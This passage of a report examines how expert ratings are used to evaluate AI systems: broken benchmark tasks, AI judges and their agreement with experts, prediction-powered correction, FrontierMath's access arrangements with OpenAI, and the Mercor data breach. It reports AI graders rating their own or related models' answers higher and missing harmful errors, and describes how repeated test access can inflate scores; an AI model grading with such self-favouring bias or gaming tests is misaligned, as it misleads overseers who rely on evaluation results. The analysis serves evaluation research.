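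OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and found 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the test is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more of the test may be broken.

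### Rewards for questions that models fail

Paying for questions that AI models get wrong also rewards questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys because of honest mistakes, and only the questions that the models fail are kept. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 flawed questions remain too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 / 240).

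Prize money makes this worse if it tempts people to submit doubtful questions, but the problem can also arise without prizes, as it did in SWE-bench, whose tasks came from ordinary software projects. As models improved, they solved more of the sound tasks, so faulty ones made up a growing share of the unsolved tasks. If 80 of 500 tasks are impossible and a model solves half of the rest, the impossible tasks account for 28% of its failures. That share rises to 79% once the model solves 95% of the rest.

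An evaluator who pays experts to write hard questions should also pay to have those questions checked. A second expert could solve each question without seeing the answer key and earn a bonus for any error that a third expert confirms. Reviewers should also check some of the questions that models get right. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that its model often failed, which is a poor way to find tests that accept bad fixes.

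### Does monitoring raters help?

Time-tracking software like Mercor's can expose someone who bills for hours they didn't work, and perhaps an account that two people share, but it can't measure how carefully a cardiologist thinks about an answer.

It is an open question whether monitoring improves experts' ratings and whether it drives good experts away. The 2023 Prolific experiment provides weak, indirect evidence that strict rules have drawbacks. Among summaries that the detector classed as human, those by workers told directly not to use AI kept about 6% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Blocking copy and paste reduced AI use, but Veselovsky and colleagues point out that it also removed one of the best clues for detecting AI use.

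Tracking software could well drive away some of the experts an evaluator most wants, because those with other well-paid work can most easily refuse to install it. Doctors and lawyers have another reason to refuse if the software records their screens, since the same computer may hold confidential files. Identity checks, hidden check items and audits of finished work are less intrusive and test the ratings more directly. To find out what tracking adds, an evaluator could randomly assign experts to work with or without it, then compare the two groups' accuracy and how many in each stay to the end.

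## Can AI judges stand in for experts?

An AI judge can replace experts on some narrow tasks, such as finding where a diagnosis appears in a list. On more open-ended work, some AI judges agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other, but they may still favour particular systems or miss the most harmful mistakes. Evaluators therefore need some expert ratings to check an AI judge and correct its scores.

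AI judges are attractive mainly because they cost far less than experts. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies of AI judges published in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

### Checking a judge against experts

The usual yardstick for an AI judge is whether it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other.

OpenAI compared GDPval's automated grader, a version of GPT-5 that compares a model's work with a professional's, with human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so the grader's improvement over guessing was only about three-quarters as large as that of a second expert.

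The grader agreed less with experts when judging work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which the researchers link to models' tendency to favour their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable for comparing the best models, where developers most need precision.

The AI grader also couldn't reliably mark 12 of the 220 public tasks. It has no internet access, can run only Python code and handles sounds other than speech poorly. It may display a document in different fonts from those the client would see. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the grader a full substitute for it.

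An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a wider gap. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 64% of the time and the psychologists' 60%, while the experts agreed among themselves 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement to 68% and 64%, but with 25 questions per field, a four-point gain could come from a single question.

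The reasons they gave help explain the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts worried about overwhelming a client. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and focused on whether the answer followed the request. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but evaluators should still test for these kinds of mistakes.

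Later results depend heavily on the task. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for jobs such as extracting diagnoses from a text, and a clinician's check found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96. Error annotation is harder. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues found that only 49.5% of AI annotations were completely correct, or 56.5% for models that reason before answering. That was similar to skilled crowd workers, though a newer AI evaluator has since matched professional translators at marking errors. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), AI judges assessed explanations of human rights rulings and reached at best fair agreement with one legal expert, but this result is uncertain because it covers only 30 documents.

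### What an agreement rate can hide

Suppose experts would pass 70 out of 100 answers from each of two models, and an AI judge agrees with the experts on 90 answers from each. If the judge wrongly passes ten of the first model's answers and wrongly fails ten of the second's, it will give the first model 80% and the second 60%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with experts at a rate of r, its score for a model can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so guaranteeing the right order would take agreement above 99% on every model, unless the evaluator knows more about the judge's mistakes.

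Philipp and colleagues measured such a bias on the German medical test MedQADE. They had nine AI raters mark answers from five models, all of which were also among the raters. Four of the five gave their own answers marks 8 to 16 percentage points higher than raters from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers 4 points lower. In five of six comparisons, raters also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4 to 12 points.

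According to the physicians, the two best models were only 9 points apart, at 66.0% and 56.6% correct, so a bias of this size could reverse their order. But the researchers measured the bias against other AI raters, so part of each measured bias could come from the other raters being too harsh.

Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. They agreed 60% of the time on average, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. When one of these models graded the others against its own answers, it scored weaker models too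 high because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

For the same reason, adding AI judges helps less than adding independent experts would. In MedQADE, the best combination of five AI raters had a kappa of 0.695 with the physicians' majority verdict, compared with 0.694 for the best single rater. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four AI judges assessed whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and combining them did not make the results more valid.

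Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to make decisions, and found that the two made correlated errors. Some of these may not have been real errors, since the human raters could have followed conventions that weren't in the rubric.

An agreement rate also counts every mistake equally. If 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, a judge could pass all ten and still agree with experts 99% of the time. Evaluators can look for this problem by testing the judge on known failures. *CLExEval* (2026) takes 142 clinical outputs that experts had scored very low and measures the share a judge passes despite being given the correct diagnosis. For a hospital, that share is probably more useful than overall agreement.

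Experts can also decline to rate an answer when they lack the knowledge to judge it. In MedQADE, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI raters abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers. Two of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. The two AI raters that abstained most were also the two that agreed least with the physicians, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

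An evaluator who wants to send doubtful cases to a specialist can't rely on these AI raters to identify them by abstaining, although a rater that knew enough to mark everything would not need to abstain. The raters ran with the least reasoning their settings allowed, and many were small models, so stronger ones might abstain more sensibly.

### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures don't show where to draw the line between a judge that is good enough and one that isn't. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for this decision. Their test compares how well the AI represents a panel of human raters with how well one of the panel's own members does. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and has five steps:

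1. Leave out one rater. On each item, compare the AI's rating and the left-out rater's rating with those of the remaining raters, and record which is closer. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the AI.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
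4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI's share beats the reduced share by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat the process for each rater, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose three lawyers and an AI judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers. With the first lawyer left out, she and the AI match the other two equally well on 70 answers. She is closer on 18 and the AI is closer on 12. Her share is therefore 0.88 and the AI's is 0.82, so without an allowance the AI would not win. With an allowance of 0.2, it only has to beat 0.68:

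t = (0.88 − 0.82 − 0.20) / (0.547 / √100) ≈ −2.6

Here 0.547 is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. If the AI really trailed the first lawyer by the full allowance, a result this favourable to the AI would occur less than 1% of the time. The AI therefore counts as beating her, even though she represented her colleagues better than it did. It passes the test if it also beats at least one of the other two lawyers.

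Across ten datasets, nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. The suggested allowance is highest for experts because their time is expensive, but a wrong rating may also do the most harm in expert work. Calderon and colleagues agree that the choice should depend partly on the consequences of mistakes, so a hospital could reasonably set an allowance much smaller than 0.2.

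Six models took the test, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three of the datasets had expert raters. On one, about emotional support for young queer people, only GPT-4o and its smaller version passed. On the other two, which covered chatbot conversations and the SummEval news summaries, no model passed at first. Three models passed on a sample of the summaries once their instructions included four rated examples.

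The summaries also showed that a judge can pass the test by approving nearly everything when bad outputs are rare. Experts had given 89% of the summaries full marks for factual consistency. Mistral, a small model that gave similarly high scores, passed the test for that quality, although its scores across all qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer ratings more weight in such cases.

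Passing shows only that a judge resembles the panel. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would get a perfect result, so the test can't reveal a mistake that most of the experts share. The same limit applies to the test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* by He, Leng and colleagues (2025), which replaces each rater in turn with an AI and checks whether agreement within the group changes. The AI blended in with people rating films, but not with people rating items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

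### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Evaluators can combine many AI ratings with a small number of expert ratings. Prediction-powered inference uses the expert ratings to estimate the error in the AI judge's average rating, then subtracts it.

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and experts rate a random sample of 200. In the sample, the judge passes 22 outputs that the experts fail and fails 10 that the experts pass. Its pass rate in the sample is therefore too high by 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 74%.

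Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the uncertainty, which can be written as

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N + (d − b²) / n)

where p is the judge's pass rate, N is the number of outputs it rated, d is the share of outputs on which it differs from the experts, b is its average error and n is the number of expert ratings. In the example, the judge and the experts differ on 32 of 200 outputs, or 16%:

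√(0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 + (0.16 − 0.06²) / 200) ≈ 0.028

The 200 expert ratings alone would give a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or about 0.031. The 10,000 AI ratings therefore add only about as much precision as 40 more expert ratings would.

Collecting more AI ratings would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert sample. A better judge would help much more:

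| Share of outputs on which judge and experts differ | Standard error | Expert ratings needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.020 | about 480 |
| 16% | 0.028 | about 240 |
| 30% | 0.039 | about 130 |

All three rows use 200 expert ratings and a judge that is 6 points too generous. In the last row, the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving a less reliable judge less weight. In the 16% example, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 0.026, about what 290 expert ratings would give without a judge. At an hour per rating and $100 an hour, the 90 extra ratings would have cost $9,000.

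The correction works only if the experts rate a random sample. If they choose the outputs that look most doubtful, they will probably overestimate the judge's errors. Each model also needs its own sample, because the judge may score one model too high and another too low. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which the evaluator uses earlier results to decide which models to compare next.

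Even a well-corrected average can fail to reveal rare dangerous outputs. If one output in 200 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.995²⁰⁰).

### When the system is better than the rater

All these methods treat the experts' verdict as the standard, which is a problem when the system is better at the task than the people or models rating it. This may already be happening on some tests. Law professors usually preferred AI answers to their colleagues', and physicians met fewer of the ClinConsensus criteria than models did.

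A judge that is weaker than the systems it rates can rank them in reverse. Suppose it marks two models against its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, of which it gets 80 right. Both models get the same 80 right, but model A gets 5 more and model B gets 15 more. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong and approves the models' mistakes, which match its own. It gives A 95 and B 85, when the true scores are 85 and 95. This example is extreme because the models never fail a question that the judge gets right, but Dorner and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 70B also ranked ten leading models badly out of order on a real test.

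Expert ratings can correct such a judge, but Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it rates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert ratings needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. A reliable reference answer or rubric can make a judge more accurate, because the judge no longer has to solve the whole problem itself.

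Human experts have an advantage here too, since checking work is often easier than producing it. They can judge whether the work suits its purpose. A ward manager who couldn't devise a better staff rota than an AI system may still know that two of the nurses can't work together. Experts can also notice omissions, such as a merger agreement that doesn't mention the pension scheme. And they can check individual steps, as when an accountant who has never heard of a tax exemption reads the statute and recalculates the bill.

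Experts are less useful when an error is hidden in a long chain of reasoning, or when a correct approach is so unfamiliar that it looks wrong. They may also be unable to predict whether a business plan or research idea will succeed, and trying it may be the only convincing test.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) gives some idea of how hard such work is to rate. Experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts for each pair. Two experts agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. It agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The experts also disagreed with each other too often for their ratings to show whether the judge was right about the quality of the reports.

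AI assistance could help experts check more. An assistant can look up every citation, rerun the calculations and point to the passage where an argument seems to fail, leaving the expert to decide whether the objection is sound. It can also look for contradictions, since a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. Looking for contradictions requires no answer key, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this method can't detect an error that several models share and repeat consistently.

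An AI assistant with the same blind spots as the system being evaluated could give an expert false confidence. It could also repeat the expert's mistake back to them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* reports that clinicians' input led models to bad recommendations as well as good ones. As a precaution, experts can form their own view before they see the AI analysis, as the engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro did.

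Most of this evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about AI judges working alone, so it doesn't show how much AI assistance improves experts' ratings. To find out, an evaluator could plant errors in some outputs and randomly assign experts to rate them with or without an AI assistant. If the assistance works, experts who have it should catch more planted errors without rejecting more sound outputs.

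## How do developers get access to expert ratings?

Developers use expert ratings to score a model or to check an AI judge. To get them, a developer can run its own panel, hire an intermediary, download published ratings, use a scoring service that hides the test items, or let an outside evaluator test the model and publish the results. A developer that can read the items and the raters' reasons learns more about what to fix, but its later scores on the same items become less informative.

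### Five arrangements

Most contracts are confidential and their terms vary, but the arrangements generally work like this:

| Arrangement | Who sees the items | Who sees the ratings and reasons | Who owns them | Who may train on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house panel | The developer and its raters | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Contract with an intermediary | The developer, the raters and often the intermediary | The developer and often the intermediary | Usually the developer | The developer, and the intermediary if the contract allows it |
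| Open dataset | Anyone | Anyone, if the publisher includes them | The publisher | Anyone the licence allows |
| Scoring service | The service and its experts | The service; the developer gets a score | The service or its funder | Usually nobody |
| Outside evaluator who publishes | The evaluator, then anyone if it releases them | The evaluator, then anyone if it releases them | The evaluator or its funder | Depends on the licence after release |

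OpenAI recruited GDPval's experts itself, so it could read all 1,320 tasks, every ranking and every written reason. A developer that hires through an intermediary can see just as much, but the intermediary may see it too, depending partly on whose software the raters use. Mercor (2026) reports that many of its customers have raters work on the customers' own platforms, which leaves Mercor with less of the customers' material.

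An intermediary may also have ties to a competitor. Metz reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was winding down its use of Scale AI after Scale's deal with Meta (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the deal was the reason.

Open datasets let outsiders check the experts' work, as Borgohain and Mariathas did with HealthBench. A dataset's licence can forbid training on it, but outsiders usually can't see what a company trained its model on. Copies also spread to other websites, where a developer may collect them by accident.

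With a scoring service, the developer provides access to its model and gets back a score. FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, works roughly like this for every developer except OpenAI. But a service can't hide its questions completely if it has to send them to a model on the developer's servers. Epoch AI avoided sending questions to the developer when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model on another company's servers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. That only works for models whose developers let others host them. For other models, the service has to trust the developer not to keep or read the questions.

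First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, publishes its referees' reports, so even developers that didn't take part can read the experts' reasons. For its third round, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each to solve ten problems. Thirty experts then met for two days in October to grade the anonymised answers for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Five days later, the project released the reports along with the problems, the human and AI solutions, the costs and the system logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the referees found the citations adequate in only four of its ten answers.

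### FrontierMath

Paid mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's several hundred problems. A computer checks the final answers, so the mathematicians apply their judgement in writing the problems and solutions rather than in rating each model. But the same questions arise about who can see their work and what those people may do with it.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a planned held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

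Many of the mathematicians didn't know this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, their non-disclosure agreements covered only the secrecy of the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

The public learned of OpenAI's involvement in stages. Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name the company but didn't get it until shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on the test. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support in the test's paper, but it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could read them until January 2025, after contributors and others had complained.

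Epoch AI's explanations differed slightly. In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access. Epoch AI later said it had been allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract allowed it to mention an AI company but not to name OpenAI. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch AI should have pushed for more openness, because "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work."

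Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would give little reassurance, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

The held-out set was meant as a check, but it wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score, which came from a test OpenAI had run itself. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said in January that his team was still developing the set. He personally believed the score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it.

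Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start, and to publish the same information. Its reports on new results now often state what OpenAI can see. For instance, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro scored as follows:

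| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but this is only weakly reassuring for the easier tiers, because with just 53 held-out problems the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points either way. The results rule out a very large advantage from access, but not a moderate one. OpenAI could also read those 53 problems and, in principle, pay someone to solve them, though there is no evidence that it did.

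The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence in this of over-fitting, meaning that the model was tuned to the visible problems. But if the sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems may be easier. If they are, a model could score equally well on both sets and still have an unfair advantage on the visible problems.

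A better check would be to run other companies' models on both sets. If OpenAI's models did relatively better on the visible problems than its competitors' models, a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain it. Burkert and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure bias in their grammar test.

### What repeated feedback does to a score

A developer can weaken a test even without training on its items.

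Several commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that the main benefit of access was that OpenAI could test its models whenever it liked. A single score measures how good a finished model is. A developer that can run the test every day can try a change on a small model, then keep or drop it depending on the score. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, argues that a developer could also use the problems to check a second model that scores reasoning during training. The main model would then benefit from the problems without training on them.

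Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the score by chance. Suppose every version of a model would pass half of all possible items, so that none is really better than the others. The developer tests them all on the same items and reports the highest score:

| Versions tested | Expected best score on 100 items | Expected best score on 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 53% |
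| 20 | 59% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |

On fresh items, the winning version would score 50% again. The table assumes that luck affects each version independently, but versions of one model tend to pass the same items, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

Detailed feedback helps developers improve a model, but it also makes it easier to fit the model to the test. For example, telling GPT-5 to check its layout raised its win rate on GDPval, and clients would presumably welcome tidier work. But after twenty rounds of such changes on the same 220 tasks, some of the gains would probably come from habits that help only on those tasks or with those graders.

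### Remedies and their cost in expert hours

Held-out sets are useful for detecting this, but they have to be large. If a model passes about half of the items in two equally hard sets of n items each, the standard error of the gap between its scores is √(0.5 / n). A ten-point gap therefore reaches two standard errors when each set has 200 items, and a five-point gap when each has 800. If an item takes seven hours of professional work, as GDPval's tasks did, the held-out set alone requires 1,400 hours for the ten-point gap and 5,600 for the five-point gap. If experts also grade the answers, the evaluator has to pay for that grading each time it tests a model. The set also gradually becomes less useful if the developer keeps getting scores on it.

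Fresh items avoid that problem, but experts have to repeat the work each time. If First Proof's thirty reviewers each worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on at most 50 answers, or at least 9.6 hours per answer. That doesn't include finding and solving the problems. FrontierMath's problems may have been fairly cheap by comparison. A commenter on LessWrong cited job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem, which would come to $90,000 to $300,000 for 300 problems, before salaries and review.

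New items also make progress harder to measure. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous round, but the new problems may have been easier. The organisers could check by running the older model on the new problems, but grading its ten answers at the same rate would take almost another 100 hours.

Limits on submissions save expert time. In the 100-item example, cutting the number of versions from twenty to five also reduces the inflation from about nine points to six. But developers get fewer chances to learn what went wrong. The evaluator also has to prevent developers from getting extra attempts by entering through a partner or under another name.

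A compromise is to give developers a score straight away and release the items and reasons only when a replacement set is ready. This needs little extra expert time at first, but the experts must keep writing replacements. Fewer people can also find mistakes while the items are secret. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

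More than a year of published FrontierMath scores had relied on a test with many faults. Outsiders could check the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam and publish what they found, but few people could read most of FrontierMath's problems. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret should budget for an audit of them. Even at two hours per problem, rechecking all 350 FrontierMath problems would have taken 700 expert hours.

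In mathematics, evaluators can also use unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 from a list of 652 open problems and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A computer checks every proof, so experts are needed mainly to choose the problems and state them precisely. This approach doesn't work for legal opinions or treatment plans, which a computer can't check.

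### Who can afford access

A large developer can pay for a panel and keep everything the panel produces. Through its deal with Epoch AI, OpenAI also got practice material that its competitors couldn't get, though they could still learn their own scores. For example, xAI paid for a test of Grok 4. Epoch AI, which had kept the right to publish any result, reported that the model solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems.

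Smaller developers and academics mostly use what others release. Anyone can run a model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, but the other 1,100 are private, and the public tasks don't come with experts to grade new work.

OpenAI's method would cost about $198,000 at $100 an hour, but a small team could still get a useful estimate for about $22,000 by using one comparison per task instead of nine. With the invented variances from the earlier GDPval example, the standard error rises only from 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to separate two models a few points apart. The team also can't easily tell whether a newer model was trained on the public tasks.

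Outside evaluators can reduce the inequality in access by grading every team's work. First Proof's reviewers graded two systems by academic teams alongside entries from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all the teams can read the reports. But running a system for the evaluation can still be expensive. The best system, ProofCouncil, cost $1,888 to run on ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

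### Confidentiality on both sides

Experts often draw on real work when they write test items, and that work may belong to a client or former employer. A lawyer who uploads an old contract could break a duty of confidence even if she removes the names. Details such as a rare illness or an unusual takeover can still identify the people involved. Writing a new document with the same structure and invented facts is safer, but it takes longer and may lose some of the details that made the original difficult.

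Intermediaries can't assume that every contributor will be so careful. According to BHRRC's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*, a lawsuit against Mercor alleges that clients' models trained on materials that other companies may own. The lawsuit also alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims.

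Raters need to be anonymous to the developers whose models they judge. A doctor who rates a company's model harshly, for example, may later want a job there. The evaluator can give each rater a code number and store the list of names separately, so that the developer sees each rater's specialty and ratings but not their name. In a very small field, the specialty alone may be enough to identify the rater.

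Developers often want ratings of models they haven't released. Epoch AI, for example, tested GPT-5.4 before its release. A rater who sees such a model's answers could describe them to a competitor or a journalist. Requests for ratings can also reveal a developer's plans. If a developer suddenly hires fifty tax accountants and sends them a detailed rubric, an intermediary can guess what the developer's next model is supposed to do.

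### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. Mercor, one of the companies that used it, confirmed the breach to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor later told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded their personal information.

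The size of the theft is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data. According to a complaint summarised on Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* page, about three terabytes of this came from video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government identity documents. Mercor says the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people. That would be less than 1% of five million, so Mercor's description and the class action's figure could both be accurate.

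The Next Web also reported that the breach might have exposed how leading developers train their models. Mercor says the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers use their own platforms. It has shared its detailed findings only with those customers, so outsiders can't tell how many test items or ratings the hackers took, if any. Any stolen test items may no longer be safe to use as a held-out set, even if nobody has published them.

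Meta paused its work with Mercor and then ended it after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which can't be true of Meta. Mercor's other large customers seem to have stayed. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, when Mercor was discussing an investment that would double its valuation.

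An intermediary can limit the harm from a future breach by deleting interview recordings and passport copies once it has confirmed an expert's identity. Experts can't change their face or voice the way they can replace a passport. However, a recording can help expose a shared account, so the intermediary may have a good reason to keep it until the project ends.

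## How could public money pay for expert raters?

A government could employ expert raters itself, pay another organisation to hire them, or make AI developers pay into a fund that hires them. The main argument for public funding is that ratings cost a lot to produce but little to share, and private buyers mostly want them in lucrative fields. The US government has paid people to judge search results, and shared their judgements, since 1992. For AI systems, public money has gone mostly to safety testing, and broader schemes to fund raters are still proposals.

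### Why private buyers leave gaps

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published set of expert ratings nearly fits this definition. Suppose a test of AI advice about medicines in a language with few speakers would cost $230,000, roughly what ClinConsensus cost to build, and would be worth $40,000 to each of ten hospitals. The test would be worth $400,000 to the hospitals together, but none would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A health ministry could pay for the test and let all ten use it.

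The argument has limits. A public body can share scores freely, but it has to keep held-out items from developers. Ratings of a particular model also lose most of their value when the developer replaces the model. Tasks, criteria and rated examples stay useful longer, so they are better candidates for public funding.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some idea of where private money has gone. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks, including its own, and had an AI judge match their questions to the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for 923 occupations. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks matches five or more questions. By that measure, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) and 924 of the 18,797 tasks (5%).

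The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations and 5 of the 7 legal ones, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries. They are more likely to cover occupations whose workers earn more in total. They test lawyers' work heavily but barely test the work of legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect those jobs about as much.

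Mercor sells the expert work that goes into such benchmarks, so it could sell work to fill the gaps on the map. Its selection rules also make the gaps look larger, so the map is better evidence that gaps exist than of their size. Mercor left out tests that leading models have nearly mastered, and tests that ask a model for advice instead of having it carry out a task. The second rule would exclude HealthBench and ClinConsensus, which may explain part of the low figure for healthcare. Mercor also gave priority to economically valuable work, which could help to explain why lawyers are better covered than court clerks. It calls the results provisional and accepts that an incomplete list understates coverage.

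### The precedent of the Text Retrieval Conference

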